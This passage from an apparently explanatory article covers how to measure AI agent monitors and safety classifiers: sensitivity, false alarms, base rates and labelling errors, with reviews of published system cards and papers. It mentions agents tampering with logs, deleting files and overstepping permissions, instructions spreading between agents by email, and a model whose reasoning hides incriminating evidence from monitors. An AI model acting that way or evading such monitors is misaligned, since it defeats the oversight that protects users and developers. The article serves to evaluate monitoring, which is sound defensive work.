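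The best version saved up to half the labelling that a random sample would have required. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people supply the labels and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also samples likely errors more heavily within each group. Even so, halving the work may not be enough. If one passed comment in 1,000 breaks the rules, which Wei and colleagues give as a typical rate, estimating that rate to within 20% requires labelling about 96,000 randomly chosen comments.

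Weighting can change a sensitivity estimate substantially. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners to look for problems such as unclear instructions about answer format. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. Reviewers found 20 transcripts with unclear format instructions, and one scanner had flagged 14 of them (70%). After weighting, its sensitivity was 25% (interval 13% to 51%), because the six it missed represented many more unreviewed transcripts.

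### Other ways to find missed cases

A second way of finding dangerous transcripts can show how many the screen missed. Suppose customers report 20 dangerous transcripts, and the screen had flagged 18 of them. If customers are equally likely to report a dangerous transcript whether or not the screen flagged it, the screen's sensitivity is about 90%.

Both methods may favour blatant cases. Suppose half the dangerous transcripts are blatant, and the screen catches 99% of those and 81% of the subtle ones. If customers notice only the blatant ones, the sensitivity estimated from the overlap will be 99%, although the true figure is 90%.

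*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a method that might be more independent of an ordinary monitor. It compares the actions of different groups of agents and shows reviewers the actions that are unusually common in one group. On each of three test sets, reviewers found a confirmed problem within the first four actions. This is an efficient way to discover a new kind of misbehaviour, but finding the first case quickly doesn't show what share of all cases the method would find.

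A screen's records sometimes contain evidence of the cases it missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check also passed a set of 220 conversations, even though the language model that scored them had noted a suspected bug in 125. The check did not use these notes and was designed to fail a conversation only for technical breakdowns and certain fixed errors. A search for missed cases should have started with the notes. The conversations were tests weighted towards difficult situations, so ordinary customers would probably have encountered fewer defects.

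Evaluators can also plant known dangerous transcripts among those that reviewers read in an audit, to measure how many the reviewers miss. If they catch 16 of 20, a sample of 1,000 in which they find nothing dangerous gives only as much evidence as about 800 transcripts read without error, and the upper limit on cases the screen missed rises from 296 to about 370. Careful reviewers do miss things, as happened when two people labelled the same 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on had real defects that one of them had overlooked.

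Planted cases are hard to make realistic. Mohl and colleagues gave agents the correct answers to benchmark tasks, but the agents often did the work honestly anyway, leaving nothing in the transcript for a scanner to catch. The scanners almost always flagged agents that were told to reveal they had the answer, but real agents would rarely be so obvious. Mohl and colleagues used the planted cases only to develop the scanners and left them out of the reported results.

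### Wrong labels

Up to now, the reviewers' labels have been correct. If reviewers or a judge model wrongly label 1% of the harmless transcripts as dangerous, they create 999 false positives, about ten for each of the 100 real ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula:

labelled rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

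Here sensitivity and specificity describe the labeller, not the screen. If the labeller has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%, and the true rate is 0.1%, the labelled rate is 1.099%, about eleven times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge model's errors inflate the measured rate when the true rate is low.

The effect on the screen's apparent sensitivity depends on which harmless transcripts are mislabelled. The labeller's errors might be random, or they might be on the same 999 transcripts that the screen got wrong.

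| | Correct labels | Random errors | Same errors as the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | 100 | 1,099 | 1,099 |
| Flagged among those | 90 | 100 | 1,089 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Apparent precision | 8.3% | 9.2% | 100% |

The same rate of labelling error can therefore make a good screen look useless or nearly perfect.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the labelled rate in 1978, which solves the formula above for the true rate:

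true rate = (labelled rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the correction accurately gives 0.1%. But if the evaluator thought the labeller's specificity was 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long warned against applying this correction indiscriminately, and this example of a rare outcome shows why. The correction also can't help if the labeller never finds anything, as with the coffee brand's automated check, because there is no labelled rate to correct.

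When dangerous cases are rare, it is more practical to have a second person read every transcript labelled dangerous. In the example, this would take 1,099 extra readings and remove most of the false positives. It wouldn't find dangerous transcripts that the first labeller called harmless.

Labels can also mean different things on the two sides of the threshold. A company might investigate every flagged transcript thoroughly but have a judge model check the unflagged ones only briefly. De Groot and colleagues describe this problem in a study of a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while those with a negative result had a phone call after 7 to 10 days. Some patients with negative results had X-rays against the study's plan. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the results, a negative result was less reliable than the original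 study had reported and fell short of the 97% reliability that doctors wanted for ruling out a fracture. They recommend reporting results separately for each kind of check.

### When labels and screen use the same evidence

The last column of the labelling-error table is most realistic when the labeller relies on the same clues as the screen. Psychologists call this overlap criterion contamination. Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when the test result is part of the evidence for the diagnosis.

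Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined DonkeyRail, a guardrail meant to detect malicious instructions spreading between AI agents by email. It scores how closely the wording of an agent's reply matches earlier emails. In its original test set of 2,995 replies, each label depended on whether the reply contained a fixed roleplay phrase. Copied wording could therefore both raise a reply's score and decide its label, and the AUC was 0.998.

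Xiao based the new labels on behaviour instead. A planted email told an agent to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. The agent's reply counted as harmful only if the next two agents both did the sum with new ticket numbers. In two experiments with the model GPT-6 Luna, 32 of 144 replies met this standard, and none of the 144 contained the old phrase. DonkeyRail's AUC was 0.76 for separating the 32 from replies that didn't spread the instruction, but 0.53, barely better than chance, for separating the 32 from legitimate replies. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote an email or reuse it as a template, which made the second comparison especially hard for a guardrail that measures copying.

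Xiao acknowledges that the fall from 0.998 doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone, because the replies came from different populations. Isolating that effect would require both kinds of label on the same replies. But Xiao also proves that a perfect AUC against one label guarantees nothing about the AUC against another.

A score can have an AUC of 1 against the test set's labels and any AUC from 0 to 1 against real danger, because the labels can be wrong. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the test set labels everything above 0.5 as dangerous. The AUC against these labels is 1. Now suppose that, at every score, the label is right with probability a. A randomly chosen case that is truly dangerous is then in the upper half with probability a, and a randomly chosen harmless one is in the lower half with probability a. Both happen with probability a², and the dangerous case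 then always scores higher. The two cases are in the same half with probability 2a(1 − a), and the dangerous one then scores higher half the time. The AUC against real danger is therefore a² + a(1 − a), which equals a.

A company has a similar problem if its screen and its judge model are both language models with similar instructions. The screen can also influence human reviewers if they see its output first. In Mohl and colleagues' development set, where reviewers worked without the scanners, one scanner caught 53% of the cases in which an agent had access to the answers. In the final test, where reviewers could see the scanners' output, the same scanner caught 70%. The two sets had only some benchmarks in common and the intervals overlap, so the scanners' output may not have influenced the reviewers. Hiding the output until reviewers had recorded their labels would have ruled out that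 influence.

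## Reporting sensitivity and misses at a stated false-alarm rate

An evaluator who has found the missed cases, or a fair sample of them, can calculate the screen's sensitivity. The report should give it together with the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a screen can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every transcript, or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging none. A screen that flags 90% of transcripts at random has the same sensitivity as the company's screen, but it would send the reviewers 90,000 transcripts.

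With the normally distributed scores used earlier, the company can get any row of this table from the same screen by moving the threshold.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Missed, of 100 dangerous | False alarms, of 99,900 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1 | 9,990 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 30 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 54 | 10 |

The false-negative rate can show the stakes more clearly than sensitivity does. When sensitivity drops from 99% to 90%, which sounds modest, the false-negative rate rises from 1% to 10%, so the screen misses ten times as many dangerous transcripts.

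### Finley's tornado forecasts

The classic warning against using the overall proportion correct instead comes from 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had spent three months classifying conditions in 18 districts twice a day as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, treats these classifications as forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" and pools the results.

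| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Not forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The two rates clearly distinguish Finley's forecasts from the never-forecast rule. Finley's sensitivity was 28 out of 51 (55%), and his false-positive rate was 72 out of 2,752 (2.6%). Both rates are zero for the never-forecast rule.

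The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a single score later that year. Suppose a fraction i of the forecasts come from an infallible forecaster, and the rest from someone who predicts a tornado at random with probability q. Sensitivity is then i + (1 − i)q, and the false-positive rate is (1 − i)q. Subtracting the second from the first leaves i, which Peirce took as the measure of success. Finley scores 0.523 and the never-forecast rule scores 0.

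Peirce's score is much better than the proportion correct, but it can't replace the two rates. In the threshold table above, the first two rows both score 0.89, although one has ten times as many misses as the other and a tenth as many false alarms. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, notes that the score approaches the sensitivity when events are rare.

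Finley acknowledged that his 800 or so reporting stations couldn't cover the districts and that their reports were incomplete. If the stations overlooked some tornadoes, some of his 2,680 correct negatives were really misses, and some of his 72 false alarms were hits.

### Setting the threshold before the test

An evaluator who tries several thresholds on the test data and reports the best one will overstate how well the screen works. It is better to settle the threshold first:

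1. Decide how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. If they can read about 1,000 harmless transcripts a month out of 99,900, the company can afford a false-positive rate of about 1%.
2. Run the screen on a set of harmless transcripts from the traffic it will monitor, and put the threshold where 1% of them reach it.
3. Freeze the threshold, together with the model version, its instructions and any rule for combining scores.
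4. Run the frozen screen on new cases, both dangerous and harmless.
5. Report the four counts and the false-positive rate among the new harmless cases, which will rarely be exactly the 1% target.

Step 2 doesn't use any dangerous transcripts, so a shortage of them is no reason to skip it. The evaluator can save every positive case for the test, as long as the developers haven't used those cases to build the screen.

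The error from skipping step 2 can be large. Suppose a test set has 100 harmless cases, and the evaluator sets the threshold just above the second-highest harmless score so that only one is a false alarm. The evaluator would report a false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate on new harmless cases would average 2/101, or about 2%. If the evaluator allows k false alarms among n harmless cases in this way, the average is (k + 1)/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the score distribution, provided no scores are tied. With ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless cases, the average is 1.1%, so the bias nearly disappears with many harmless cases.

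### How many harmless cases a low rate requires

The rule of three applies to false alarms as well as to misses. An evaluator needs 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to support a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and 30,000 to support a rate below 0.01%.

As with misses, a good screen will often fail the smallest possible test, so planning for more cases is better. With 20,000 cases, a screen could raise up to 12 false alarms and still support the claim that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A screen with a true rate of 0.05% has about a 79% chance of passing this test. Near-identical transcripts provide less evidence than independent ones, as with the overlapping test runs described earlier.

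The company can run the screen on a random sample of 20,000 transcripts from its traffic and have people read only the flagged ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, the sample will contain about 20 dangerous transcripts, too few to noticeably affect the denominator of the false-alarm rate.

Those 20 dangerous transcripts do affect the numerator of the false-alarm rate, so someone has to read the flagged transcripts. At the strictest threshold in the table, the screen would flag about nine of the 20 and two harmless ones. An evaluator who assumed that all ordinary traffic was harmless would count about 11 false alarms instead of two, and report more than five times the true rate.

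### Separate results for each type of behaviour

A single sensitivity figure can hide a type of behaviour that the screen always misses. Suppose the company's 100 dangerous transcripts consist of 70 in which the agent misused a password, 20 in which it deleted files and 10 in which it tampered with logs. If the screen caught every case of the first two types and none of the third, its overall sensitivity would still be 90%. If log tampering then became five times as common, overall sensitivity would fall to 64%, although the screen was no worse at detecting any of the three types.

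Finley's results also vary when split by period.

| Forecasts | Tornadoes forecast | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 6 of 13 | 46% | 4.9% |
| April, 8-hour | 11 of 14 | 79% | 1.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 8 of 14 | 57% | 0.4% |
| May, 16-hour | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3.6% |

His April forecasts were better than his March ones on both rates, so a different threshold can't explain the difference. Chance might explain much of it, since each row has so few tornadoes. But small groups are a reason to print each group's counts rather than merge the groups. The screen missed all ten log-tampering cases, which is enough to show that its sensitivity to log tampering is probably below 26%.

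The evaluator should define the types before the test, because anyone with enough freedom to regroup the misses afterwards can find a type on which the screen did badly, or hide one.

### Reasoning before classifying

Many monitors are language models, which can reason through a case before they answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves their performance on two tasks: detecting unsafe prompts and responses, and detecting answers that a reference text didn't support. Each model classified the same items with and without writing out its reasoning first. An item's score was the probability that the model gave to the label "unsafe", or to its equivalent in the second task.

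These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with no special training for the task, averaged over nine safety datasets.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall proportion correct | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Sensitivity at a 15% false-positive rate | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Sensitivity at 5% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Sensitivity at 3% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| Sensitivity at 1% | 24.1% | 36.1% |

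A team choosing by either of the first two rows would pick reasoning, which leads by a small margin. If the team could tolerate only a 1% false-positive rate, that choice would make it miss 76 of every 100 unsafe items instead of 64.

The loss was greater for a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to detect unsafe text. With reasoning and the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items, with a false-positive rate of 15.3%. When the threshold was tightened to allow a false-positive rate of only 1%, its sensitivity fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning. These figures are averages, and the individual results varied widely. On HarmBench, the reasoning version caught 89.0% of harmful responses at the default threshold and none at a false-positive rate of 1%.

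Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Reasoning pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one example, a model's estimated probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% before reasoning to 99% afterwards. If more than 1% of harmless items score that high, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% requires a threshold above those scores, which also misses many unsafe items.

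Reasoning didn't always reduce sensitivity. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid research, the model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false-positive rate there was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so there were few confident errors for a stricter threshold to exclude. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised sensitivity to 79.2%, and on the other reference-text datasets the average generally did about as well as the better method.

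Sensitivity also depended on the source of the score. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, its average sensitivity on the safety datasets at a 1% false-positive rate was 10.0% without reasoning, compared with 30.6% using label probabilities. The researchers suspect that the stated numbers take too few distinct values. If 5% of harmless items tie for the top score, no threshold can give a false-positive rate of 1%, because the screen must flag all of them or none. An evaluator whose judge model marks transcripts out of ten could easily have this problem.

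These experiments used open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on public datasets of short texts, so they are weak evidence about how much reasoning would help or hurt a current monitor of agent transcripts. They are much stronger evidence that overall accuracy can't show whether reasoning helps or hurts. The threshold also seems to have been fitted separately to each dataset's harmless items, so a company using one frozen threshold for all its traffic should expect less clear-cut results.

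### Probes trained on a few positive cases

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In principle, a probe could detect dishonesty that doesn't show in the model's output, but developers may have only a handful of confirmed examples to train it on.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive cases. They compared adding an equal number of negative cases with adding many more (1,750 for spam emails and 340 for dishonest answers). They tested the probes on balanced sets of new cases and reported AUC and sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate. The table gives the average effect of the extra negative cases on the five probes with the highest AUC.

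| Test | Change in AUC | Change in sensitivity at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam text messages (probes trained on emails) | +0.012 | −3.1 points |

On the text messages, adding the extra negatives raised AUC but slightly lowered sensitivity at the chosen false-positive rate. A developer who looked only at AUC would therefore have chosen the probe that caught less spam. The differences are small, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call the text-message results inconclusive. In the first two rows, which are more useful, dishonest answers had the larger gain in AUC, but the gain in sensitivity was nearly three times as large for spam emails.

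They also used a language model to write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by only 0.026 but sensitivity by 10.4 points. Increasing them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the style of the generated messages.

The word "reliable" in the title needs some qualification. The researchers acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model. They also removed the emails that the underlying model misclassified, because they wanted to test whether a probe can find information the model already has. That is reasonable for their question, but the sensitivities describe a filtered set that probably leaves out many of the hardest cases. Because they had so few positives, they used fixed settings for the main results rather than setting aside data for tuning. Anyone deploying such a probe could still set its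 threshold on spare negative cases.

### What AI developers report

Of the developers' documents discussed here, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* comes closest to the reporting recommended above. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action without asking the user. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about the flagged ones before blocking any.

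| | False-positive rate (10,000 real actions) | Missed, real cases of overstepping (52) | Missed, synthetic data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Readers get both error rates, the number of cases behind each, and separate results for two types of danger. Merging the types would give a miss rate of about 6.3%, because the synthetic cases greatly outnumber the real ones, and would hide the 17% miss rate for the real cases.

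The post doesn't give error counts or intervals. A miss rate of 17% is presumably nine out of 52, which has a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. But 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions, which can't be a count. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, and printing the counts would have made this clear. The developers also tuned the first stage on the same 52 cases, so its 6.6% is probably too low. We can't tell whether the second stage's reasoning does better than a stricter first-stage threshold would, because the post doesn't give the first stage's sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The post also doesn't give a base rate, which readers need to calculate precision.

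Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better counts of detections and misses but no false-alarm rate. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each tester received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both.

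The post doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment, and a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% can't be used instead, because the developers have since changed the classifier. The difference is so large that the classifier is very likely better at detecting these commands, unless it also blocks a great many harmless ones. If many testers saw the same command, though, the classifier's result is based on fewer than 1,053 separate cases.

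Anthropic also had outside testers at Apollo Research attack the classifier, then strengthened it and had them test it again on attacks its developers had never seen. This is the right way to check that a fix works on new cases. On these attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of what the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of what the earlier version had caught. The overall drop in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, combines the new attacks with ones the developers had seen. Anthropic doesn't give the false-positive rate before and after the change, so some of the improvement could come from the classifier flagging more readily.

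OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) claims in its introduction that the new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users, but gives no sensitivity or false-positive rate with this claim. The ratio is hard to interpret alone, because a company that went from randomly blocking 1% of requests to randomly blocking 10% would also stop ten times as much harmful activity.

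The same card estimates how often the model would break each of several content rules, and warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. For harassment, the estimate is 8.6 violations per 100,000 conversation turns. If the labeller wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000, those errors could account for the whole estimate. OpenAI mostly compares the new model with its predecessor using the same labelling process, which is sensible because the labeller's errors should affect both models similarly.

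That defence is weaker when the new model is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation mentioned earlier, and that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour, which would also reduce the number of flags. Astra was better at staying within its authorised limits in other OpenAI tests, so the fall in flags may well reflect better behaviour. But a reader would need the monitor's sensitivity for each model to estimate how much of the fall does.

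OpenAI has also described monitoring its own coding agents for five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent records and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. These counts give only an upper bound on the false-positive rate, which would be about 0.01% or less even if every moderate alert had been wrong.

The company also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is the kind of overlap check described in the previous section, and it is more informative when there are more cases. If employees reported only five cases, the monitor's sensitivity to cases like those could be as low as 55%.

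## Working out precision at the real base rate

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate measure how often a screen flags dangerous and harmless transcripts, respectively. A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript wants to know how likely it is to be dangerous. That probability is the screen's precision, which depends on both rates and on how common dangerous transcripts are.

### From error rates to precision

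Bayes' rule converts the probability of a flag given danger into the probability of danger given a flag. Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Dangerous transcripts that the screen flags make up a share ps of the pool, and harmless ones that it flags make up (1 − p)f. Precision is the dangerous part of all these flags:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The same calculation is easier in odds, the number of dangerous transcripts for each harmless one. In the running example, the odds are 1 to 999 before screening. A flag multiplies them by s/f, which is 0.90/0.01, or 90, so they become 90 to 999. That means 90 of every 1,089 flagged transcripts are dangerous, or 8.3%. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio. An evaluator can measure it once and apply it at any base rate, provided the error rates stay the same.

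| Base rate | Flags per 100,000 transcripts | Dangerous ones among them | Precision | Flags per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,500 | 45,000 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 9,000 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1,890 | 900 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 112 |

If a review takes ten minutes, reviewers need about two hours to find each real case at a base rate of 0.1%, and about 19 hours at 0.01%. If the company makes its agent ten times safer, so that the base rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, reviewers will still read about 1,000 transcripts a month but will find nine dangerous ones instead of 90.

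### Why a balanced test set misleads

An evaluator who tests the screen on 100 dangerous and 100 harmless transcripts should expect 90 correct flags and one false alarm, a precision of 98.9%. In the company's own traffic, however, about 92% of flags are wrong. Precision from any test set that oversamples dangerous transcripts needs recalculating at the real base rate.

A balanced set also makes large differences between screens look small. Suppose a second screen has the same sensitivity but flags only 0.1% of harmless transcripts. Its precision would be 99.9% instead of 98.9% on the balanced set, but 47% instead of 8.3% in the company's traffic. Reviewers there would read about two flags per real case instead of 12.

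Readers can sometimes recover the likelihood ratio from a published precision. On a balanced set, it is precision divided by 1 minus precision, so 98.9% gives about 90. But rounding matters a lot near 100%. A precision reported as "99%" could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which at a base rate of 0.1% corresponds to a precision between 6% and 17%. Reporting the numbers of true and false positives would remove this uncertainty.

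### Meehl and Rosen's condition

With so many wrong flags, a company might do better to ignore the screen. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, gave a condition for deciding this by the total number of errors. Flagging nobody misses every positive case, a share p of the pool. Acting on the screen's flags corrects ps of those errors but adds (1 − p)f false alarms. It therefore reduces total errors only if ps is greater than (1 − p)f, or

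p / (1 − p) > f / s

Flags reduce total errors only when more of them are right than wrong, so precision must be above 50%. For this to hold, the odds of a positive case must exceed the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, sets out the algebra that Meehl and Rosen only alluded to.

For the company's screen, f/s is 0.011, so it makes fewer errors than flagging nobody only if the base rate is above about 1.1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the screen makes 1,009 errors and flagging nobody makes 100. At 1% the totals are close, with 1,090 errors for the screen and 1,000 for flagging nobody. At 2% the screen does much better, with 1,180 errors against 2,000.

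The company could meet the condition by raising its threshold. With the false-positive rate at 0.01%, the screen would miss 54 of the 100 dangerous transcripts and raise ten false alarms. That makes 64 errors, fewer than the 100 from flagging nobody, but the screen would be a poor way to catch dangerous behaviour.

### When the two errors differ in cost

Suppose catching a dangerous transcript is worth B, and each false alarm costs C. The screen pays if psB is greater than (1 − p)fC, or

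B / C > (1 − p)f / (ps)

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per case caught, which is 999/90 in the example. The screen is worth using if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the harm of about 11 false alarms. At a base rate of 0.01%, the benefit would have to outweigh the harm of about 111 false alarms. When B and C are equal, the inequality reduces to Meehl and Rosen's condition.

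Eleven false alarms take less than two hours to read at ten minutes each, which is surely a reasonable use of time for most dangers worth monitoring. Eleven might be too many if every flag automatically stopped a customer's job.

Catching a case doesn't always prevent the harm, either. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, allow for this in a formula for events such as cardiac arrests in hospital. The share of the expected loss that a screen saves is

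sensitivity × (e − k / precision)

Here e is the chance that acting on a correct flag prevents the loss, and k is the cost of acting on one flag divided by the cost of one event. Suppose a review costs $20 and a dangerous transcript that nobody stops costs $1,000, so k is 0.02. If reviewers always act in time, the company saves 68% of what the dangerous transcripts would have cost. If they act in time for only half of the correct flags, it saves 23%, and below about 24% the reviews cost more than they save. The formula also includes the cost of reviewing correct flags, so its break-even with perfect prevention is 12 reviews per catch instead of 11 false alarms.

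Bulgakov and Turchin point out that the ratio k is much easier to estimate than either cost alone. They also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms start to ignore real ones. If the company's reviewers got used to harmless flags and let a fifth of the dangerous ones through, only 72 of the 100 would be stopped, and the break-even would rise from 11 false alarms to about 14.

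The figure of 11 false alarms per catch is an average over all the flags, so it can't justify the threshold alone. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lose 20 catches and avoid 899 false alarms, about 45 for each catch lost. A company that will accept up to 20 false alarms per catch should therefore use the screen, but with a stricter threshold. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% would add nine catches, each with about 1,000 more false alarms, which only a very serious danger could justify.

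### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known example of these trade-offs is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical US government workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the Council expected in practice, based on the evidence. The Council calls a threshold "suspicious" if it catches most spies and "friendly" if it clears most innocent people.

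| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Other employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Other employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| False alarms per spy caught | 200 | 20 |
| Overall proportion correct | 84.0% | 99.5% |

(The last three rows follow from the Council's counts. Those counts hold up reasonably well: two normal curves of equal spread with an AUC of 0.90 give about 1,660 and 40 false alarms.)

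At the friendly threshold, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing it provides almost no reassurance, because one in 1,000 of all employees is a spy, compared with one in 1,245 of those who pass. The National Research Council had reason to worry about this, because its discussions with officials in several agencies suggested a widespread belief that anyone who passed was "cleared".

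If the same test, with the same error rates, is given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per catch far more than accuracy or the threshold does. Lowering the base rate from one in two to one in 1,000 multiplies that number by about 1,000, while switching between the two thresholds in the table changes it only tenfold. So seeing the polygraph work in criminal investigations doesn't show that it will work for screening staff.

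Neither threshold meets Meehl and Rosen's condition, since they produce 1,600 and 47 errors, while testing nobody produces ten. Catching a spy might well be worth 200 false alarms if each took ten minutes of reading to check. But there is no follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph for someone who fails one. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which effectively suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees, though it might deter spies or prompt confessions. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

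Unlike with a failed polygraph, a reviewer can usually tell whether a flag on a transcript is correct by reading the transcript. This is the main reason a precision of 8% can be acceptable for a monitor of AI agents when 5% was unacceptable for the polygraph.

The Council also discussed an official proposal to give the polygraph only to FBI staff who could pose the greatest risk. This would reduce the number of false alarms, but each failed test would be just as likely to be wrong unless the chosen group contained a higher share of spies. Suppose 60 of the company's 100 dangerous transcripts are among the 10,000 in which the agent had administrator access. Screening only those 10,000 would raise the base rate to 0.6% and precision to 35%, but the company would miss the other 40 dangerous transcripts.

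The Council advised against a full cost-benefit calculation for polygraph screening. It thought that many of the estimates would be weak, and that no common scale existed for comparing a laboratory's morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It suggested looking at the possible sensitivities, the false alarms per catch at each one, and whether any combination is acceptable. An evaluator of a monitor can do the same. A figure such as eleven false alarms per catch describes the screen and the pool, and whoever is responsible for the decision can judge whether it is acceptable without assigning a value to a catch.

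### Assumed base rates in AI evaluations

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict that an agent is about to do something unethical. It contains 1,000 short written plans in ethical and unethical versions, and the monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The pairing makes the benchmark roughly balanced, so the paper recalculates precision at an assumed base rate of 8% and reports it beside the false-negative rate. The last column here shows precision calculated with the same formula at a base rate of 0.1%.

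| Monitor | False-negative rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | 10% or more |

The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of the unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the monitors in their overall comparison met both criteria. Reporting the two figures together makes the monitors' weaknesses easy to see. Recalculating precision for a base rate of 8% also changes the ranking. On the balanced benchmark, Gemma3-27B had a higher average F1 (a score that combines precision and sensitivity) than GPT-5.4, 0.839 to 0.815. At the 8% base rate, about two-thirds of Gemma's flags would be wrong, and perhaps none of GPT-5.4's.

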